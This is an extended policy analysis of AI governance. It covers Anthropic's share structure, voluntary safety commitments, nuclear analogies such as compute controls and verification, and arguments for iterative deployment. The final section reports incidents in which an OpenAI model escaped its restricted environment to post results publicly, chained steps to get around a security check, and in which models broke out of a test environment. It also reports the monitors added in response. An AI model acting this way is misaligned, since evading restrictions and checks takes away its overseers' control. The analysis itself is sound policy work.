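Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On 26 October, Anthropic began the process of selling shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company will have five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

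Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Because their votes come from the special share, they can give away this equity and still control the company. That control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the arrangement for 90 days. The pledges could distribute a great deal of money, but the founders choose the causes, and the pledges do not give anyone better access to AI.

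This structure makes it hard for investors to force Anthropic to put profit first, but it does not let the public enforce the company's mission. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but not to AI safety in particular.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three put financial interest first in any conflict, whatever their structure. Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a partial exception. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the government unrestricted military use of its AI. Desmarais recounts that officials then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. OpenAI took the contract, signing its own agreement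 with the Pentagon on 28 February. Anthropic had accepted a real loss, though it gained some customers who were boycotting ChatGPT.

The same month, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer committed to pausing regardless of what other developers did. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and it recommended stricter measures for the whole industry. Mowshowitz likewise reads the October filing as a sign that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic's argument has force, but the company already had rivals when it made the promise.

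In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those restrictions in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google could remove the pledge, although it was clear, because it was only a company policy.

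### Promises to governments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and using AI to help address society's greatest challenges.

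In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, counting only what each company had itself disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

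The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple came last with 13 per cent. On protecting model weights the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (One version of the study also gives 22.9 per cent for this. That cannot be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each, which would make the average no higher than 21 per cent.)

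A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because it may guard its weights well without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full disclosure could help thieves. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no such models and passed automatically. No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology, one of the few that dealt directly with the wider public.

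The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent, but the members may have been more careful already. Studies of Responsible Care in the chemical industry faced the same problem.

The promises were worded so vaguely that companies could easily claim to have kept them. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* gives the example of the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. They still arguably kept the promise as written.

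In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations, including China's Zhipu and the Emirati company G42, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Each would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But the organisations set these levels themselves, and could change their approach if they explained why.

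Many signatories published frameworks, but following them has been harder. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, which shows that a promise about deployment depends heavily on how a company defines the term.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. When its Astra model neared the critical level for cyberattacks, the company paused some of its training, as its Preparedness Framework led people to expect. But Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it every year, and had never specified the safeguards for a model at that level. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would add those safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

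A California law, SB 53, has made part of this system binding. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. In May, OpenAI wrote a separate, narrower framework to comply with this law and with European rules. It omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. OpenAI kept its broader promises in its other framework, where breaking them carries no fine. The new framework also mostly covers models in use outside the company, although the July attack came from models still in testing.

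### Federal action in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now licenses AI models in practice.

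The withdrawal showed that a government can quickly take a widely used model out of service, at least when the model runs on its developer's own computers. Aviation regulators can similarly ground a fleet, but they normally publish the fault and the repair that will let the aircraft fly again. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, so developers faced a penalty without a published standard, whereas the White House commitments had given them a published standard without a penalty.

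### Trigger, judge, penalty and cost

The four features that separated the more reliable promises about gene splicing, CFCs and chemical plants can be applied to AI as well.

| Promise | Trigger or target | Outside judge | Penalty | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-competing clause, 2018 | Safer rival likely to reach AGI within two years | None named | None stated | Possibly its whole business | Still published, never used |
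| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | No AI for weapons | None | None | Lost military contracts | Dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI's profit caps, 2019 | Fixed limit on returns | State attorneys general | Legal action | Harder to raise money | Dropped in 2025 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly vague | None | None | Mostly modest | Public evidence for about half |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Safety measures fall behind | None with power to enforce it | None | Falling behind rivals | Unilateral promise dropped in 2026 |
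| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Levels each company sets | None required | None in the commitments | A delayed or cancelled model | Many frameworks, uneven compliance |
| OpenAI's restructuring conditions, 2025 | Specific powers and deadlines | State attorneys general | Court action | Some delayed releases | Board deadline met, quality of oversight disputed |

OpenAI's profit caps were specific and legally binding, but they did not last. Investors wanted them removed, and OpenAI needed the investors. The public stood to benefit from the caps but was not a party to the contracts. Only the attorneys general could represent the public, and they used their influence mainly to protect the nonprofit's control.

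The promises that developers dropped had also become harder to keep as AI needed more capital, military demand grew and rivals caught up. A law that made every leading developer pause at the same threshold would make Anthropic's promise easier to keep, just as the Montreal Protocol made it easier for DuPont to keep its promise.

None of the promises in the table sets a target for how many people should benefit from AI, at what price or by when. Rural electrification was easier to judge because officials could count the farms with power. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a yearly report on the company's mission, which could include similar figures on who uses its AI and who cannot afford it.

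## The nuclear comparison in AI policy, 2017 to 2026

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it argued that careless rivals would keep developing AI. People who want rules that bind all rivals, including foreign ones, often cite nuclear weapons, because competing states eventually accepted some limits on them. Others use nuclear history to argue for a nearly opposite policy of building AI faster. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

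### What Hatz's review found

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that linked AI with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then checked the reference lists of the works that qualified. To qualify, a work had to study some part of nuclear history or theory and make a recommendation about AI. Forty-three works qualified. An early one, from 2017, compared how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology.

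Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas: the first attempts to govern a new technology, international security, international institutions and treaties, and safety regulation within a country. The review's main finding is that a comparison can help even where the technologies differ. It can supply a concept, such as the arms race. One group combined that concept with theories of commercial competition in a model, which showed that spending on safety can sometimes raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. A comparison can also supply a warning. The Baruch Plan failed partly because it looked like an attempt to preserve an American lead, and China would probably find an AI plan that looked that way just as unfair. Statesmen also once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium mines, which makes it harder to dismiss equally bold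 proposals for AI as naive.

Hatz's selection criteria limit what this finding can show. The review excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI. These criteria would exclude many of the most careless uses of the comparison. The review therefore shows that careful scholars can learn something useful from nuclear history, but not how often the comparison misleads politicians who know only the slogan.

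### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed modelling an international body for the most advanced AI on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has made a similar proposal.

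Most of the studies Hatz reviewed express doubts about this idea. IAEA inspectors count and weigh physical material, while AI is software that changes quickly and spreads easily. The agency has also struggled to enforce its rules. In February 2026, more than 60 specialists in AI, nuclear policy and national security met in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that these specialists doubted anyone could build a full equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI.

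A further problem, which gets less attention, is that the IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civil material to make them. Limits on American and Russian weapons came from separate treaties with their own inspections. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) observes that people who apply nuclear history to AI often treat these two kinds of verification as one. An AI agency closely modeled on the IAEA would inspect countries that are not building the most powerful AI and do little to restrain the United States or China, which are.

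Supporters can reply that nobody has to copy the whole agency. Several proposals combine some of its functions, such as setting standards and doing technical research, with features of other bodies, including the UN's climate science panel. Vermeer sees a nuclear-style body as an option for AI that is dangerous, expensive and physically easy to monitor, but adds that governments would have to agree on the risks. The body would also have to assure other countries that they could share the benefits without building their own AI industry.

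That more modest version is plausible and closer to how the IAEA developed. The agency opened in 1957 with far weaker powers than it has now, and it gained the right to look widely for undeclared activities only after inspectors had missed Iraq's weapons programme. Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" should say whether they mean the agency as it was in 1957 or as it was forty years later.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

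In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project and race to obtain advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects these and other examples, and Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession* notes that President Trump has repeatedly used a similar phrase.

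The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme with one customer. Several people at the Washington meeting objected that the phrase hides the most important fact about AI today, that private companies build most of it and the government can't manage it through central secrecy. The companies also have little need for a government programme to fund them. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, compared with more than $400 billion of capital investment in AI data centres.

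Supporters may mean only that the government should treat AI as urgent and help with electricity, sites and security. Those are reasonable aims, but the comparison also implies that one country can win a race and then stay ahead. The United States got the bomb first, but its monopoly lasted only four years, and Vermeer points out that the hope of preserving it persisted for years after becoming implausible.

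Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the same project. He argues against leaving much of the work on AI safety until just before anyone builds very powerful AI, as some people propose. He expects that even security as tight as the wartime laboratory's would let the main ideas leak, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time left to make its system safe. His argument seems a better use of the history than the commission's because it relies on what happened to the project's secrets rather than on a general sense of national effort.

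### Chips in place of uranium

The most developed idea that AI policy has borrowed from nuclear policy is governing "compute", the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and the most advanced AI similarly needs very large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Hatz describes a 2024 study in which Girish Sastry and colleagues argue for governing chips because governments can find and count them much more easily than data or ideas.

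*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would agree on a limit on the computation used to train any model. A registry would track advanced chips from the factory to the buyer, sellers would have to check their customers' identities, and some chips would stop working without a renewed licence. Auditors would compare the records with what the data centres had done. The proposal draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, though Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the hardware is not ready.

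In a paper for the Washington meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment objected that "fissile material is not compute". Physics largely determines how much plutonium makes a bomb, so the IAEA can use the same figure, 8 kilograms, for decades. No similar figure exists for the compute needed to make a dangerous AI model, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training.

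The problem gets worse as methods improve. Suppose governments set the limit at 10²⁵ operations, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today is at four times the limit, but three years later an equally capable model takes only 5 × 10²⁴ operations (4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2³), half the permitted amount.

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this and propose that experts lower the limit whenever tests show that a smaller training run can match an older, larger one. That would help, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules, and regulators would always be reacting to a method that someone had already found. Chip controls can probably slow the spread of the most powerful AI for a few years, but they are much less suited to permanently preventing anyone from gaining a particular ability.

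### Whether anyone could check

A limit on AI training is of little use to a government that cannot tell whether its rivals are obeying it. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control offers the most hopeful view of verification. In Hatz's summary, Baker argues that verifying AI limits might become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled successfully, if governments focus on chips and start developing the methods and institutions before they need them.

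That standard is lower than it may sound, because nuclear inspectors were good at checking declared material and visible missiles but often missed hidden programmes. A very large data centre seems hard to hide, more like a missile than a secret germ laboratory, because it fills buildings and uses a lot of power. Baker's argument is therefore strongest for very large training runs. It applies less well to small improvements to existing models, or to how people use models after training.

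In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that secrecy is the harder problem. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. Seismologists could not have worked out the right number, because it depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

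Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records that were hard to alter, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. But records detailed enough to reassure a rival might also reveal how a company trains its models. Better AI would make this worse, since inspectors could use it both to detect cheating and to work out secrets from the same records. Hiding more of the records would leave more doubt, which opponents at home could use to demand still more inspections.

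Cryptography might make it possible to verify how a chip has been used without revealing the details, but governments would still have to want the agreement. Daley thinks mutual warning would appeal to both sides only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that thought it was about to win would have no reason to give its rival notice. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could add greatly to a state's power, and that belief would make such a bargain hard to reach.

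Panda likewise considers politics, more than technology, the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and he expects the same with AI. He still recommends doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. This fits Baker's advice, and the work is a small burden compared with having no methods ready when governments want them.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. According to Hatz, member countries would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members.

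Of all the ideas borrowed from nuclear policy, this comes closest to combining the promises of safety and broad benefit. It also has an advantage over Eisenhower's plan, because a country that offers AI over the internet can cut off a user who breaks the terms, as long as the model stays on the supplier's computers. Canada, by contrast, could not take back the reactor that India used to make plutonium.

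The same power makes the offer less attractive to the countries receiving it. A hospital system or tax office that relied on foreign AI would depend on the supplier's government for continued access, and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how fast access can end. Critics also warn that a club of rich countries would deepen global inequality, a complaint that developing countries have long made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

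Panda calls it "a tall task" to find a similar bargain between countries that have advanced AI, those that nearly have it and those that don't. The NPT's promise of help was vague, and many members felt cheated. Chips for Peace would need to set how much computing or access each member would get and who would pay for it. Without those terms, it would repeat the weakest part of Atoms for Peace, the promise of electricity, which mostly failed to reach the places Eisenhower had described.

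### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first, so neither had much to gain from attacking. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea in 2025 as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. They argued that if one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example by attacking its data centres, and that no country would try because every country would expect this. Their wider strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

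MAIM depends on noticing the danger in time. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a training run that is about to produce something decisive may look like any other. Panda points out that news of a breakthrough might not spread at once. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, but analysts argued over what the traces meant, and President Truman seems to have kept doubting that the Soviets had the bomb.

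MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a country would strike first at a rival that had attacked nobody, rather than threaten to retaliate against an attack. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, after which inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, is a closer precedent than the Cold War stand-off. A country that feared sabotage of its data centres would have similar reasons to spread them out, bury them or move them abroad, and to keep inspectors away.

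One advantage of the threat is that people might believe it. A cyberattack that ruins a training run need not kill anyone, so a government could carry it out without risking its own cities, at least at first. MAIM helps explain why a race to superintelligence might provoke attacks, but it gives much less reason to expect that fear of those attacks would keep the peace.

### Rules borrowed from nuclear power

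Some studies make a less dramatic comparison, with nuclear power plants, and Hatz finds this group the most optimistic. Altman has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American plants. Some researchers recommend "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below an agreed level before going ahead. Others recommend that companies decide in advance which failures they must report.

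Nuclear engineers can often identify which valve or pump might fail and estimate how often, but AI developers usually can't make such predictions because nobody fully understands how a large model produces its answers. People at the Washington meeting called models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so certifying a model on one task may reveal little about its performance on another. Incident reporting therefore probably transfers to AI better than licensing based on calculated odds of failure. It worked in aviation and nuclear power even where engineers had misunderstood the danger beforehand.

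Cristian Trout's 2024 study draws on nuclear liability law. Under most versions of that law, a plant's operator is liable for an accident even if another company supplied the faulty part. The operator must carry insurance, and its liability is capped, though the government sometimes covers losses above the cap. Victims then know whom to claim from. The idea is attractive for AI because a developer, a business customer and a user might each blame the others.

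AI lacks some of the conditions that the American nuclear liability system depends on. A reactor accident happens at a known place with a licensed owner, while harm from AI may come from a copy that a stranger has altered. The shared layer of American nuclear insurance spreads the cost of an accident over 95 reactors, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI. A liability cap would also weaken a developer's reason to prevent the worst accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act's cap does for reactor owners. Requiring developers to carry insurance looks more useful than copying the cap.

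In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another, the phrase Joseph Rees used for nuclear utilities. One company's disaster could discredit the rest. But most utilities had local monopolies, and all had a regulator that could close their plants. AI companies compete fiercely, so they have more to lose by sharing what goes wrong than the utilities did.

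### Where the technologies differ

The objections to these proposals come back to six differences, and each one damages a different set of tools.

| Nuclear weapons | AI | What the difference breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material that inspectors can weigh | Software that people can copy at almost no cost | Accounting, once a model leaks |
| States run the programmes | Private companies build most leading models | Treaties that restrain only governments |
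| One main use | Uses throughout the economy | Outright bans, and a line between civil and military work |
| Never on sale to the public | Millions of users, and some models free to download | Recall, and locks that users cannot remove |
| Hiroshima showed the danger | Experts disagree about the worst risks | Agreement on what to forbid |
| Treaties took years or decades | New models appear within months | Fixed limits and slow negotiation |

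Private companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). The paper also argues that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military work, while the AI system that helps a chemist design a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. It is right about AI but exaggerates the contrast, because enrichment plants can also serve either purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed international ownership of these plants for that reason.

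After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb could do, but the United States and the Soviet Union still failed to agree on control in 1946, and the NPT opened for signature only 23 years after the bombing. The shared sense of danger that many writers say AI lacks therefore did not bring quick agreement on nuclear weapons. AI may never have a single event like Hiroshima. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, suggests that the better comparison is with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. A danger like that is real but gives governments no obvious moment to act.

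Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should limit what countries do with AI and worry less about stopping its spread. They cite the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which requires navies to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest similar notice of AI accidents or large training runs. They also favour the approach of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state answerable for its companies. A similar rule for AI would directly address one of the six differences, since a government that had to answer for a developer abroad would have more reason to supervise it at home.

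### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has already tried to restrict something that anyone could copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was used and developed almost entirely by governments. Then publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would no longer be able to read them.

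According to Vermeer, the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research and failed. It also warned a professional society of engineers that a conference on cryptography would break arms export rules, which led to bad publicity and hearings in Congress. In 1979 the NSA changed course and began talking with universities, and the two sides agreed that the government had a legitimate need to review some of the research.

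That agreement did not last. For two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and refused to approve exports of strong ones unless the maker kept a spare key that officials could request. For much of the 1990s the usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values (2⁴⁰). A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in under two weeks. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 128-bit key would take the same computer 2⁸⁸ times as long.

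Meanwhile, banks, shops and hospitals began to need strong encryption to do business over the internet. The National Academies concluded in a 1996 report that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Courts found that free-speech law protected some publication of computer code, and the government dropped most of the controls within a few years.

Vermeer thinks the export controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users, whom the NSA cared most about, could still get it. American software companies probably lost sales to foreign competitors. The policy also made Americans less safe, because manufacturers left the weak export versions in their products as an option. Security researchers were still finding flaws connected with those versions in 2015 and 2023.

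AI only partly resembles encryption. A small team could write an encryption program and put it on the internet even if chips were scarce. Training the most advanced AI takes far more equipment, so governments have a chance to act before the software exists. Once a company publishes a model's weights, though, encryption becomes a very close precedent. People can copy the weights indefinitely, and users can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as Klyman and Piliero point out. An order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models would achieve little against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

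The damage the encryption controls did to Americans' own security deserves at least as much attention. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and those who exploit them, so a clumsy restriction could again leave defenders with the weaker tools. Vermeer warns against policies that set national security against economic strength. The encryption controls did that and lost the support of the companies and researchers whose cooperation they needed.

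### Governing at home first

By autumn 2026, several nuclear specialists were arguing that the comparison had distorted AI policy. In September, Gibbons compared the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei can likewise decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. The harm would come later and through other people's misuse, but Gibbons thinks the comparison helps when it draws attention to how much one person can decide. She wants the US government to have time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

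The comparison is uncomfortable for the companies, though it isn't exact. Unlike a president, whom voters choose, a chief executive is chosen by nobody outside the company. However, courts, customers and boards can restrain a chief executive in ways that nobody could restrain a president during a launch. California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring that let a safety committee stop a release, in an attempt to keep such a decision from resting with one person.

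Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Christopher David LaRoche and Panda, who write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. Of the six differences, this is probably the most damaging to the case for copying a nuclear institution. Nuclear controls aim to keep a dangerous technology away from almost everyone, whereas an AI company makes its money by giving as many people as possible access to its models.

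LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an October podcast, that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent work is to govern the technology at home before aiming for international frameworks. The history partly supports them. In 1946 Congress put American nuclear plants under civilian control while talks at the United Nations were failing. But that law did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and AI companies can cite foreign competition against any domestic rule that slows them down.

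Domestic law and an international agreement are also more closely linked than this order suggests. In Daley's imagined agreement between the United States and China, national laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep the records inspectors needed. A country that already required those records would have a working system to offer a rival and would know from experience which records revealed secrets.

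## The argument that AI can be made safe after deployment

A government that regulates AI at home still has to decide when a developer must show that a system is safe. Many people in the industry think much of this work can happen only once people are using the system, and they cite older technologies in support. Their argument has four steps:

1. Boilers, cars, aircraft and other dangerous technologies became safe through use.
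2. This worked because people could see the failures, survive them and correct them.
3. People will also be able to see, survive and correct the failures of AI.
4. So deploying AI helps to make it safe.

In its strongest form, the argument includes the claim that waiting also carries risks. No laboratory can reproduce what millions of people will do with a new system, so a developer that holds it back learns less about its faults. If the developer later releases something far more powerful, society will have had no practice with anything like it. Opponents therefore have to show both that release is dangerous and that waiting would be safer.

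### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that "discontinuous" scenario, developers could learn little about AGI from earlier systems and could only practise by treating those weaker systems with great caution. OpenAI now expects a "continuous" series of steadily more useful systems, each of which helps people make the next one safe. It therefore holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" and favours iterative deployment, which means releasing each system in turn and learning safety lessons from its use.

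OpenAI attached some important conditions to this position. It doesn't assume that lessons from one model will hold for later ones trained differently. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might limit them to trusted users or release only the technologies they had developed. These conditions make the position more cautious than the slogan, but they leave OpenAI to judge when a model is too risky.

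### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known comparison with aircraft in a 2023 TIME interview. He mocked the idea that someone will switch on a superintelligent system and immediately lose control of it, comparing this to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on board without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expected the same of AI. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. Gizmodo reported that LeCun also argued that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

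In LeCun's example, sensible engineers test the jet before anyone boards, so the example supports testing before deployment at least as well as it supports learning afterwards. De Havilland tested the Comet beyond what the rules required, but that testing was not enough.

LeCun's more important claim, which he still holds, is that there is plenty of time because nobody has a good design for superintelligent AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that AI will remain a tool "for a long time" and that people will still be its boss. In April, he told an audience at Brown that large language models are not the future of AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

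He may be right that human-like intelligence needs a different approach, but AI may become dangerous before anyone finds it. OpenAI's chief scientist points out in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI can be very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things. By mid-2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The turbojet comparison is reassuring only if dangerous abilities are still far off.

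### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the most thorough general case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent harm before it happens, with resilience, in which many people try things, make mistakes and recover. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of the book, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict what was coming and knew what to do about it. Otherwise he thought precautions were likely to waste money and block benefits, including benefits to safety. People know little about what future AI will do or how to control it, so his rule seems to favour trial and error.

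Wildavsky (1979) made the core of this argument in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a scientific magazine, four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. He objected to forbidding anything new until someone could guarantee that it would do no harm, a test the steam engine would have failed. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people fix what went wrong, so fewer trials leave more faults undiscovered.

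But Wildavsky's theory depends on keeping mistakes small. He held that a system stays safe because its parts take risks and some fail, as when one steamboat explodes and other builders learn from it. This doesn't work if one part's failure can destroy the whole system. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accepted that when people believe the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, they need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky also wanted a variety of energy sources, and would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate. The same reasoning counts against relying on a few companies' AI models throughout the economy, because a fault in one model would appear in many places at once.

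Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer as new technologies arrive, so they do more good than harm. Short replied that scientists had discovered many "new" hazards by studying things already in use, and that governments had helped by monitoring public health. People could learn from those errors partly because someone had prepared to look for them. Short also objected that adding up benefits and harms ignores who bears each. Passengers choose to board an aircraft, but someone harmed by another person's AI system may never have used one.

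### How older technologies became safe

Boilers, cars and aircraft became much safer while people were using them, but use alone did not make them safe. Aviation needed investigators who could find the cause of a crash and regulators who could ground a fleet. Car makers knew of good remedies long before most drivers had them. With gene splicing, scientists wrote the rules first and relaxed them as they learned more.

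Making technologies safe after deployment seems to have worked best where people could see, survive and correct the failures. A steamboat boiler explosion was obvious and destroyed one boat. CFCs were much harder to deal with because the damage was invisible for decades and slow to undo. The argument for deploying AI therefore depends mainly on whether its failures will be more like boiler explosions or ozone loss.

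### Whether people can see the failures

The best recent evidence for learning through use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. In one case the model was told to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at such restrictions. In another case it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a security check.

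OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

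This is a success for iterative deployment, though the account is OpenAI's own and covers a short period. It also involved a small group of staff under close monitoring, so it supports careful, staged release much more than quick release to the public. The day after OpenAI published the account, it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment in the attack that reached Hugging Face, and whatever OpenAI had learned from the earlier pause had not prevented this.

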